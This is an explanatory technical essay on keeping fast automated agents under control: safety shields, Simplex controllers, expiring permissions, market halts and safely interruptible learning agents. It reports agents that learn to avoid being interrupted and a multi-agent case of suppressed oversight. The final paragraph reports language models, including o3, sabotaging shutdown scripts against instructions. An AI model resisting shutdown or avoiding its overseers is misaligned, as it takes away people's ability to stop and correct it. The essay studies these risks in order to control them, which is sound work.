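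The shielded car braked earlier when the delay was longer. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a pedestrian could be three metres nearer than last observed. The shield also switched on and off repeatedly, because it acted on the worst case, which often didn't happen. No collision occurred in any test. Rounding errors in the model sometimes left the shield with no permitted action. This did no harm in the simulations but would be a serious problem on a real road. The researchers also built in a safety margin by overestimating the cars' acceleration and underestimating their braking power.

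A smaller experiment measured how much delay reduces the agent's performance. A robot in a grid world collected treasures worth one point each while a child, moving partly at random, chased it. The shield had to prevent collisions between them. When several safe replacements were available, one version of the shield favoured states far from danger (robustness), and the other favoured states that would stay safe under longer delays (controllability). The figures are averages over 100 plays of 2,000 steps each.

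| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, robustness | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Score, controllability | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Interventions, robustness | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions, controllability | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |

With three steps of delay, the robustness shield intervened 34% more often and the robot's score fell by 37%. The first step of delay did the most harm. Both versions of the shield usually picked the same replacement action, so their results were similar. However, Cano Córdoba proves that the two measures can differ by any amount in other games.

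### Beside the agent or at the centre

These results suggest how much a designer gains by putting the shield beside the agent. A central shield with a three-step round trip would have to restrict the robot as much as the shield in the last column of the table does, while a local shield with current readings could let the robot score 42.5.

In the water tank example, a central shield must act earlier than a local one because its readings are delayed. Suppose the central shield has a round trip of ten seconds. If the valve has been closed all that time, the level may have fallen by ten litres since the last reading, so the central shield must open the valve once the reading drops below 12 litres, while a shield on the tank can wait until the level drops below two. If the valve has been open, the level may have risen by 20 litres, so the central shield must close it above 77 litres, while the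 local one can wait until 97. The agent can therefore choose freely across 95 litres with a local shield and 65 with a central one. The local shield also keeps working if the link fails.

A local shield must answer within one decision period, which favours looking up precomputed results. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute the answer while the agent is on its way to the next decision. In a two-player version of Snake, this method looked 17 steps ahead in under a second, while an earlier precomputed shield in a similar setting took about six hours to look ten steps ahead. But the online computation has no guaranteed time limit, so the agent must be able to wait for it. This rules out a robotic hand that adjusts its grip every 10 milliseconds, but usually not a robot halfway down a corridor.

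Local readings must also be enough to detect the danger. A shield on the tank needs only the water level, but a shield that prevents collisions needs the other vehicles' positions and next moves.

### Several agents, several shields

Suppose two delivery robots reach a corridor crossing at the same moment. Each has a shield that blocks it from entering an occupied square. The crossing is empty, so both shields allow the move, and the robots collide.

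Suppose two robots share a space where three of the four combinations of actions are safe, since they collide only if both go. Each robot's shield decides separately, so if the shields let each robot go when the other waits, they also let both go at once. To rule out the collision, one shield has to make its robot wait even when the other robot would have waited too. Better sensors wouldn't help, because the danger lies in the combination of actions.

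A single joint shield avoids this loss because it checks the robots' actions together. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a joint shield with factored shielding, in which the designer splits the joint state space into parts and gives each part a shield that checks the agents currently in it. Both methods kept the agents safe during learning without making their final policies worse. Factored shielding coped better with larger numbers of agents, because the game that must be solved to build a joint shield grows exponentially with the number of agents.

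Factored shields still need fast communication. The shield for a crossing must receive both robots' proposed actions and respond within one decision period, so it is in effect a small central controller. It can respond in time only because it is close to the robots it checks.

Shields can also coordinate without messages if the supervisor divides responsibility between them beforehand. Pranger and Könighofer cite work by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2025) that does this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each shield guarantees something about its own agent, assuming the other shields keep their guarantees. At the crossing, one robot might enter only on even-numbered steps and the other only on odd-numbered ones, with each leaving after one step. A designer can check each shield separately, and together the shields rule out a collision. However, a robot sometimes waits at an empty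 crossing, and the guarantee fails if the robots' clocks drift apart or a robot without a shield enters the building.

### A verified controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, an older design from control engineering, requires less checking than a full shield, which must evaluate every action the agent might take. It pairs a high-performing but unverified controller, such as a learned policy, with a simpler one that engineers have proved safe within a known region. A switching test hands control to the verified controller when the system is about to leave that region.

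Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at four metres a second, and the verified controller brakes at two metres per second squared. It needs 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. The robot decides every tenth of a second and travels 0.4 metres between decisions. At 4.5 metres from the wall, the test lets the learned policy continue, because the robot will still have 4.1 metres left at the next decision. At 4.1 metres, the test has to switch to the verified controller, because another step at full speed would leave only 3.7. If a central supervisor ran the test with a half-second round trip, it would have to switch up to two metres earlier, because the robot could travel that far before the order took effect.

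Könighofer and colleagues describe a related method, model predictive shielding, which checks before each action whether the safe policy could still bring the system to safety within a set number of steps. They argue that ordinary shields interfere less than Simplex, because a shield lets the agent choose any safe action, while Simplex replaces the agent's choice with the verified controller's. If the robot could avoid the wall by turning, a shield would let it turn, but Simplex would make it brake. However, engineers can use Simplex when they know one reliable way to stay safe but cannot solve the whole game.

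### Cooling Google's data centres

In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Google and DeepMind described a cooling system for Google's data centres that combined a slow learned controller with local checks. Every five minutes, the controller, which ran in the cloud, collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the controller picked the settings with the lowest predicted use that met a list of safety constraints. It discarded low-confidence actions. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen settings against a separate set of constraints before applying them.

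Operators could take over at any time, and the site then returned to its ordinary rules, much as a Simplex system falls back on its verified controller. The companies reported energy savings of about 12% at launch and about 30% after nine months. They had kept the controller within narrow limits, which gave up some savings for reliability.

Five minutes between updates is short for a large cooling system, and local equipment keeps running in the meantime. The local checks were engineering limits, without the formal proof that comes with a shield. The savings are the companies' own figures and compare the system with its past performance. They date from 2018, so they do not show how Google runs its cooling today. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) later reported smaller savings of about 9% and 13% in live tests at two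 commercial sites.

### Wrong models and missing rules

A shield's guarantee holds only if its model is right about what can happen. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the agent wins if the environment makes a move that the model excludes, and the guarantee no longer applies after that. For example, if a faulty valve lets in three litres a second, a shield that permits opening it at 93 litres could let the tank overfill to 102.

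The model's probabilities don't have to be right, however. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model is enough to enforce a rule that only forbids certain states, as long as it includes every transition that can really occur. Extra transitions don't make the shield less safe, but they do make it more cautious. A designer who allowed for the faulty valve would have to forbid opening it above 90 litres, even when it was working normally.

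Even with a correct model, a shield can allow harms that its rule doesn't cover. The tank's rule covers the water level and the wear on the valve, so an agent can save energy by letting the water go cold without violating it. More seriously, a shield that only prevented collisions would not have stopped the stalled cars in San Francisco from delaying an ambulance, because the cars weren't hitting anything.

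Some shields limit the risk of each action instead of guarding against the worst case, and those risks can add up dangerously in a fast loop. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, and an almost perfectly safe action is always available too. A shield might require each action to preserve at least 90% of the best available chance of staying safe. It would permit the risky action every time, because the agent could always choose the safe one next. An agent that took the risky action 50 times would have a 99.5% chance of causing a disaster, and the robot hand makes 50 decisions in half a second. Cano Córdoba proves that limits of this kind give no overall guarantee, however strict they are.

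### Taking the shield away

An agent may not learn to avoid unsafe actions if it never experiences their consequences. Könighofer and colleagues tested this by training agents to play the game Snake with and without a shield that blocked unsafe actions, then running them with the shield off. In most experiments, the agents trained with a shield behaved less safely than those trained without one. The table gives results for an agent rewarded for taking risks to cut off its opponent. In the last two rows, the agent also received a penalty for each action the shield blocked.

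| Training | Games won with the shield off | Games won with the shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

Penalties helped, but did not make up the difference. With the shield on, the way the agent had trained hardly mattered.

Carr and colleagues got a more encouraging result by removing the shield gradually. They trained agents on six tasks for 5,000 episodes each, and kept the shield fully on for the first 1,000. The figures below are safety violations, averaged over the six tasks.

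| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

Only the permanent shield prevented all violations, but agents that lost their shield suddenly still committed fewer than agents that never had one. The second result seems to contradict the Snake experiments. The results may differ because Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after they lost the shield, while Könighofer and colleagues tested policies that could not adapt. An agent has to commit some violations to learn from them, so removing the shield while it is still learning suits a simulator better than a real vehicle.

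Shielding is little used in reinforcement learning, mainly because convenient tools are lacking, according to Pranger and Könighofer. Their software, released in 2026, connects shields to standard training programs and automatically generates the safety model for a family of simple grid worlds. In one of these, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava to reach a goal. An unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, while agents with shields that limited risk to 1% or 0.1% fell in only a few times.

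For other environments, someone still has to write the model, which the two researchers call a formidable challenge. Their software also lists every state of the model, so it works only for small problems. If no available action meets the risk limit, the shield permits the least risky one.

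## Stopping agents that act before the order arrives

When a subsystem's built-in limits fail or leave something out, the supervisor can still order it to stop. A fast subsystem keeps acting until the order arrives, so some of the harm happens anyway. A subsystem that is still learning also loses reward each time it is stopped, and may learn to avoid the situations in which the supervisor stops it. A faster link reduces the harm done before the order arrives but does not prevent this avoidance.

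### How far an agent overruns

Suppose the supervisor takes t₁ seconds to detect a fault, t₂ to decide what to do and t₃ to deliver the order. A subsystem that acts r times a second then takes this many actions after the fault begins:

overrun = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

Detecting a fault often takes much longer than receiving the first report of it. That report may arrive within a quarter of a second, but the supervisor may need hundreds of reports to recognise that something is wrong. If a program makes 100 payments a second, and its supervisor needs 60 seconds to detect a fault, 20 to decide and a quarter of a second to deliver the order, the program will make 8,025 payments between the start of the fault and the order's arrival. Halving the detection time would prevent 3,000 of these payments, while instant delivery would prevent 25.

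The count understates the harm when errors compound. In the unstable system from the discussion of delay, an error grows by 10% at each step, so after 50 steps it is 117 times its original size.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of excess orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later fined the firm, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician installing new code on eight order-routing servers missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that, on the missed server, switched on a routine Knight had stopped using in 2003. That routine was originally built to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that kept count.

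While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,480 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the fault. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Soon after trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool did not display each account's limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

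Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which switched on the old routine there too.

The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of $3.15 billion. If these positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million in less than a second. The account held legitimate trades too, so an automatic cut-off might have needed a higher limit, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that could have worked much like a shield.

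Detection can take days even when messages take milliseconds. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 20 July, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

### Permissions that run out

A stop order is useless if the link to the subsystem is broken. An expiring permission avoids this problem by letting the subsystem act only while the supervisor keeps renewing the permission. If renewals stop arriving for any reason, the subsystem stops. Many machines already have a simple version called a watchdog timer, which restarts or shuts down the machine unless its main program resets the timer regularly.

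If a permission lasts L seconds after it arrives, a subsystem that loses its link can take at most r × L more actions. A working link can deliver a stop order before the permission expires, so the expiry is a backup. If the stop order gets lost, the overrun can reach r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + L), because the supervisor may have sent the last renewal just before it decided to stop the subsystem.

Short permissions limit the overrun but also halt healthy agents. Suppose the supervisor sends a renewal every second, the link loses 1% of them at random, and the subsystem acts 100 times a second. A three-second permission lapses whenever three renewals in a row are lost.

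| Permission lasts | Most actions after the link fails | A healthy agent halts about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 | 855 times a day |
| 2 seconds | 200 | 9 times a day |
| 3 seconds | 300 | once in 12 days |
| 4 seconds | 400 | once in 3 years |

Real links tend to fail for longer than four seconds. If a link goes down once a day, and the outages are exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 seconds, a four-second permission lapses in 82% of them. A 60-second permission lapses in only 5%, but lets a faulty agent take 6,000 actions.

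The best length depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let f be the number of outages a day, m their average length, and H the cost of halting a healthy agent. Now suppose that, g times a day on average, a single fault damages both the agent and its link, and that each second until the permission expires then costs c. The average daily cost is

f·H·e^(−L/m) + g·c·L

which is lowest when L = m·ln(fH ÷ gcm). With one outage a day, m = 20 seconds, H = $100, c = $1,000 and one such fault every 1,000 days, the best permission lasts 32 seconds and the daily cost is about $52. A permission of five seconds would raise the cost to $83, and one of two minutes to $120. If these faults were ten times as common, the formula would give a negative length, which means that the permission should be as short as the renewals allow.

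This calculation treats each agent separately. If the supervisor's computer fails, every permission lapses at about the same time, and a fleet of cars that stopped in place could block a city's streets, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. It may be safer to withdraw authority in stages, so that a car first slows down, then looks for a place to pull over.

A time limit also bounds the damage only if the designer knows how fast a faulty agent can act. A permission can instead cover a fixed number of actions or amount of money, which a faster agent uses up sooner. If a program renews permissions without checking what the agents are doing, their expiry protects only against a lost link. Knight's router stayed connected throughout, so a timer that only checked for a signal would have let it go on trading.

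### Halting a whole market

Financial exchanges can halt every trader at once, so they do not have to find out who is at fault. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic rule paused trading for five seconds in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completes no trades (IFM, 2011). The rule is meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

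A committee could not assess a crash in five seconds, but the exchange had already decided when to pause trading when it wrote the rule. The timing of the recovery suggests that the pause helped. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the trade publication FOW, reports that selling pressure then eased, buying increased and prices began to recover. Slides from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, and the SEC (2010) also date the rebound from the pause. According to the industry association FIA, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal.

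CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the rally, but it has an interest in defending its own rule. No one can test whether prices would have recovered without the pause. If it helped, it was probably by giving buyers time to return. The pause did not stop the large automated seller that regulators linked to the crash. According to FOW, that seller's program kept selling until 2:51.

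The pause also covered only one contract. A second shortage of buyers was developing in individual shares at about the same time, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. CME Group argued that the fragmented share markets needed similar pauses and uniform price limits. A committee advising the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short after major news, as FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports.

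The first new rule for shares, a trial in 2010, halted any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013, US exchanges began replacing these halts with price bands under a plan called Limit Up–Limit Down. For most large companies' shares, the standard band extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A single mistaken order therefore cannot produce a trade at one cent, and most brief disturbances do not need a halt.

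Bands of this kind protect prices, but they would not necessarily have protected Knight from its own orders. A band moves with the average, so a price that falls steadily by 10% over 45 minutes is never much more than half a percent below the middle of its band. A firm can also build up a ruinous position without moving the price, so it needs its own limits as well.

Traders may also rush to sell before a halt begins. Suppose a trader can save 1% by selling gradually, but expects to lose 3% if a halt leaves some shares unsold. Selling at once is better when the chance of a halt is above one third. Each trader who does so pushes the price closer to the limit and makes a halt more likely for the rest. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled it in 1994.

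The evidence that trading halts can speed up a sell-off is mixed. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7%. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening and reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule that night. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, so the episode does not show how much the rule contributed to the fall.

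Larger studies disagree too. In 2003, Cho and colleagues found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange sped up as they approached the daily upper limit, but only weak evidence of this near the lower one. In 2007, Abad and Pascual found no such acceleration in Spain, where reaching a limit started a short auction, so traders had less reason to fear being unable to sell. What happens after prices reach a limit may therefore matter as much as the limit itself.

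### Learning from interruptions

Traders who rush to beat a halt know that it may be coming, but a reinforcement learning agent can develop similar behaviour just from the rewards it loses. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5 per trip, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

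Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy instead of as part of its environment. The probability that the agent takes action a in state s is then

θ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s)

where π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the one it must follow during an interruption, such as standing still. I(s) is 1 if the interruption rule applies in state s and 0 if it does not, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys. The agent is safely interruptible if, despite any interruptions during training, π comes to perform as well as the best policy for a world in which they never happen again.

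Whether an agent passes this test can depend on a single term in its learning rule. Q-learning values an action partly by the value of the best action available in the next state, max Q(s′, a′). Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Outside the warehouse, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1, however often someone makes the robot stand still when it gets there. Sarsa values it at 0.5 if this happens half the time, so the robot goes back to sorting boxes.

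Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps exploring every state and action. Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible after a small change: when someone interrupts the agent, it updates its values with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one it was forced to take.

The agent must sometimes disobey to guarantee enough exploration, because if it always stopped in a given state, it might never learn what its other actions do there. The proof therefore starts θ below 1 and raises it gradually. In one version, θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, the agent ignores one stop order in ten on its hundredth visit and one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. A smaller c′ makes it more obedient but slows its exploration. This schedule allows for an operator who tries to interrupt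 at every step, so an agent that faces fewer interruptions could become obedient sooner. But a supervisor that needs the agent to obey every stop order should not rely on this guarantee while the agent is still learning.

Another approach is to hide the interruption. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes giving an interrupted agent false observations and rewards, so that it learns as if it were still working. The deception has to be convincing, which is probably harder for a robot in a busy street than for one in a simple simulation.

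An agent should plan for some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of a robot that has to stop at 2 a.m. every night and ought to prepare for it. Expiring permissions probably raise the same difficulty. A robot with three seconds of authority left should not start a road crossing that takes five, so it has to take the remaining time into account. But it should not learn to make renewals more likely by hiding its mistakes from the supervisor.

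### Learning from each other's interruptions

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent can learn the wrong lesson even if nobody ever interrupts it. In its example, Adam and Bob ride in two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose reward for following another car too closely. Adam, in front, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision.

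Adam's braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow closely because the extra speed outweighs the small penalty. Adam can still brake, but he no longer dares to, even if there is snow on the road. Giving each car a learning method that is safe for a single agent would not solve this, because Bob's car is adapting to what happens to Adam's.

The original definition also works poorly for a team, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and agents that learn together may never settle on a best policy. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define safety by each step of learning. The first condition is that the team keeps trying every combination of actions in every state, even as θ rises towards 1. The second is that interruptions do not change what an agent learns from a given experience:

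P(next Q | current Q-values, s, a, θ) = P(next Q | current Q-values, s, a)

Here "next Q" means the agent's table of values after the update, and "current Q-values" means the tables of all the agents. The action a is either the agent's own action or the combined actions of the whole team, depending on which the agent's own table records.

Joint-action learners, which record every agent's actions, meet the second condition if their update rule does not itself depend on θ, as in Q-learning. Once the state and all the actions are fixed, the reward and next state are the same whether Adam chose to brake or his car braked by itself. Bob's car can then learn one value for following closely when Adam's car brakes and another for when it doesn't.

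This does not remove every effect of interruptions, which can still make some combinations more common and so steer a team towards one of several stable outcomes. If an agent predicts its teammates' behaviour when choosing an action, interruptions can also affect its choices through those predictions. The tables soon become very large as the team grows.

Independent learners record only their own actions, and El Mhamdi and colleagues use a simple game to show why they fail. Two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. An interruption makes A choose 0 and B choose 1. Suppose B already prefers 1, but picks at random with probability ε in order to explore. When A chooses 0, the chance of a match is

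(ε/2)·(1 − θ)

because B must escape interruption, explore and then happen to pick 0. With ε = 0.2, A earns 1 in 10% of these attempts if nobody interrupts B, but in only 1% if θ = 0.9. If B preferred 0 instead, the figure would fall from 90% to 9%. A sees only that its own choice of 0 pays less often, so it learns about the interruptions as if they were part of the game.

The remedy is to discard every step in which any agent was interrupted. In the remaining steps, B explores and picks 0 as often as it would without interruptions, so the factor (1 − θ) disappears. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners then satisfy both conditions.

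Discarding experience is safe only if the decision to interrupt does not depend on how the step turns out. If an operator marked a step as interrupted only when a robot slipped on ice, the remaining records would suggest that the ice was never slippery. The proof avoids this problem because, in its model, the interruption comes before the step's outcome. A supervisor that stops a robot after an accident should therefore keep the record of the accident but discard the steps when the robot was following the stop order.

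Large teams may also have to discard most of their experience. If each of 100 agents is interrupted in 1% of steps, independently of the others, 37% of steps remain. If the rate is 5%, fewer than 1% of steps remain.

### When the signal is late

To know which steps to discard, each agent needs a signal, before it updates its values, that shows whether any agent in the team was interrupted during that step. El Mhamdi and colleagues consider this realistic because agents already receive a reward at every step. They do not discuss delayed signals, but their assumption implies that a delay can make the method fail. If news of B's interruption reaches A 50 steps late, A will already have learned from that step and the 49 after it.

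An agent could avoid this by acting at once but learning later. It would queue each experience until it received confirmation that no agent had been interrupted in that step. Fifty records take up little memory, and Q-learning can use old experience. If no message arrived, the agent would have to treat the step's status as unknown, because the link might have failed. The theorem does not cover this arrangement, and a team whose members change quickly might learn from records that no longer describe their behavior.

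The proofs also assume tables of values, while most current systems use neural networks, in which learning about one state changes the values of others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest learning more often from experience gathered long after an interruption, but leave this to later work. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to increase reward, are not safely interruptible in their standard form. Developers now use methods from this family to train many language models.

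Later experiments with language models give some reason for concern. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished a task. o3 sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. These tests do not show that the models learned this from earlier interruptions, because the researchers studied finished models and did not vary how often the models were interrupted in training.
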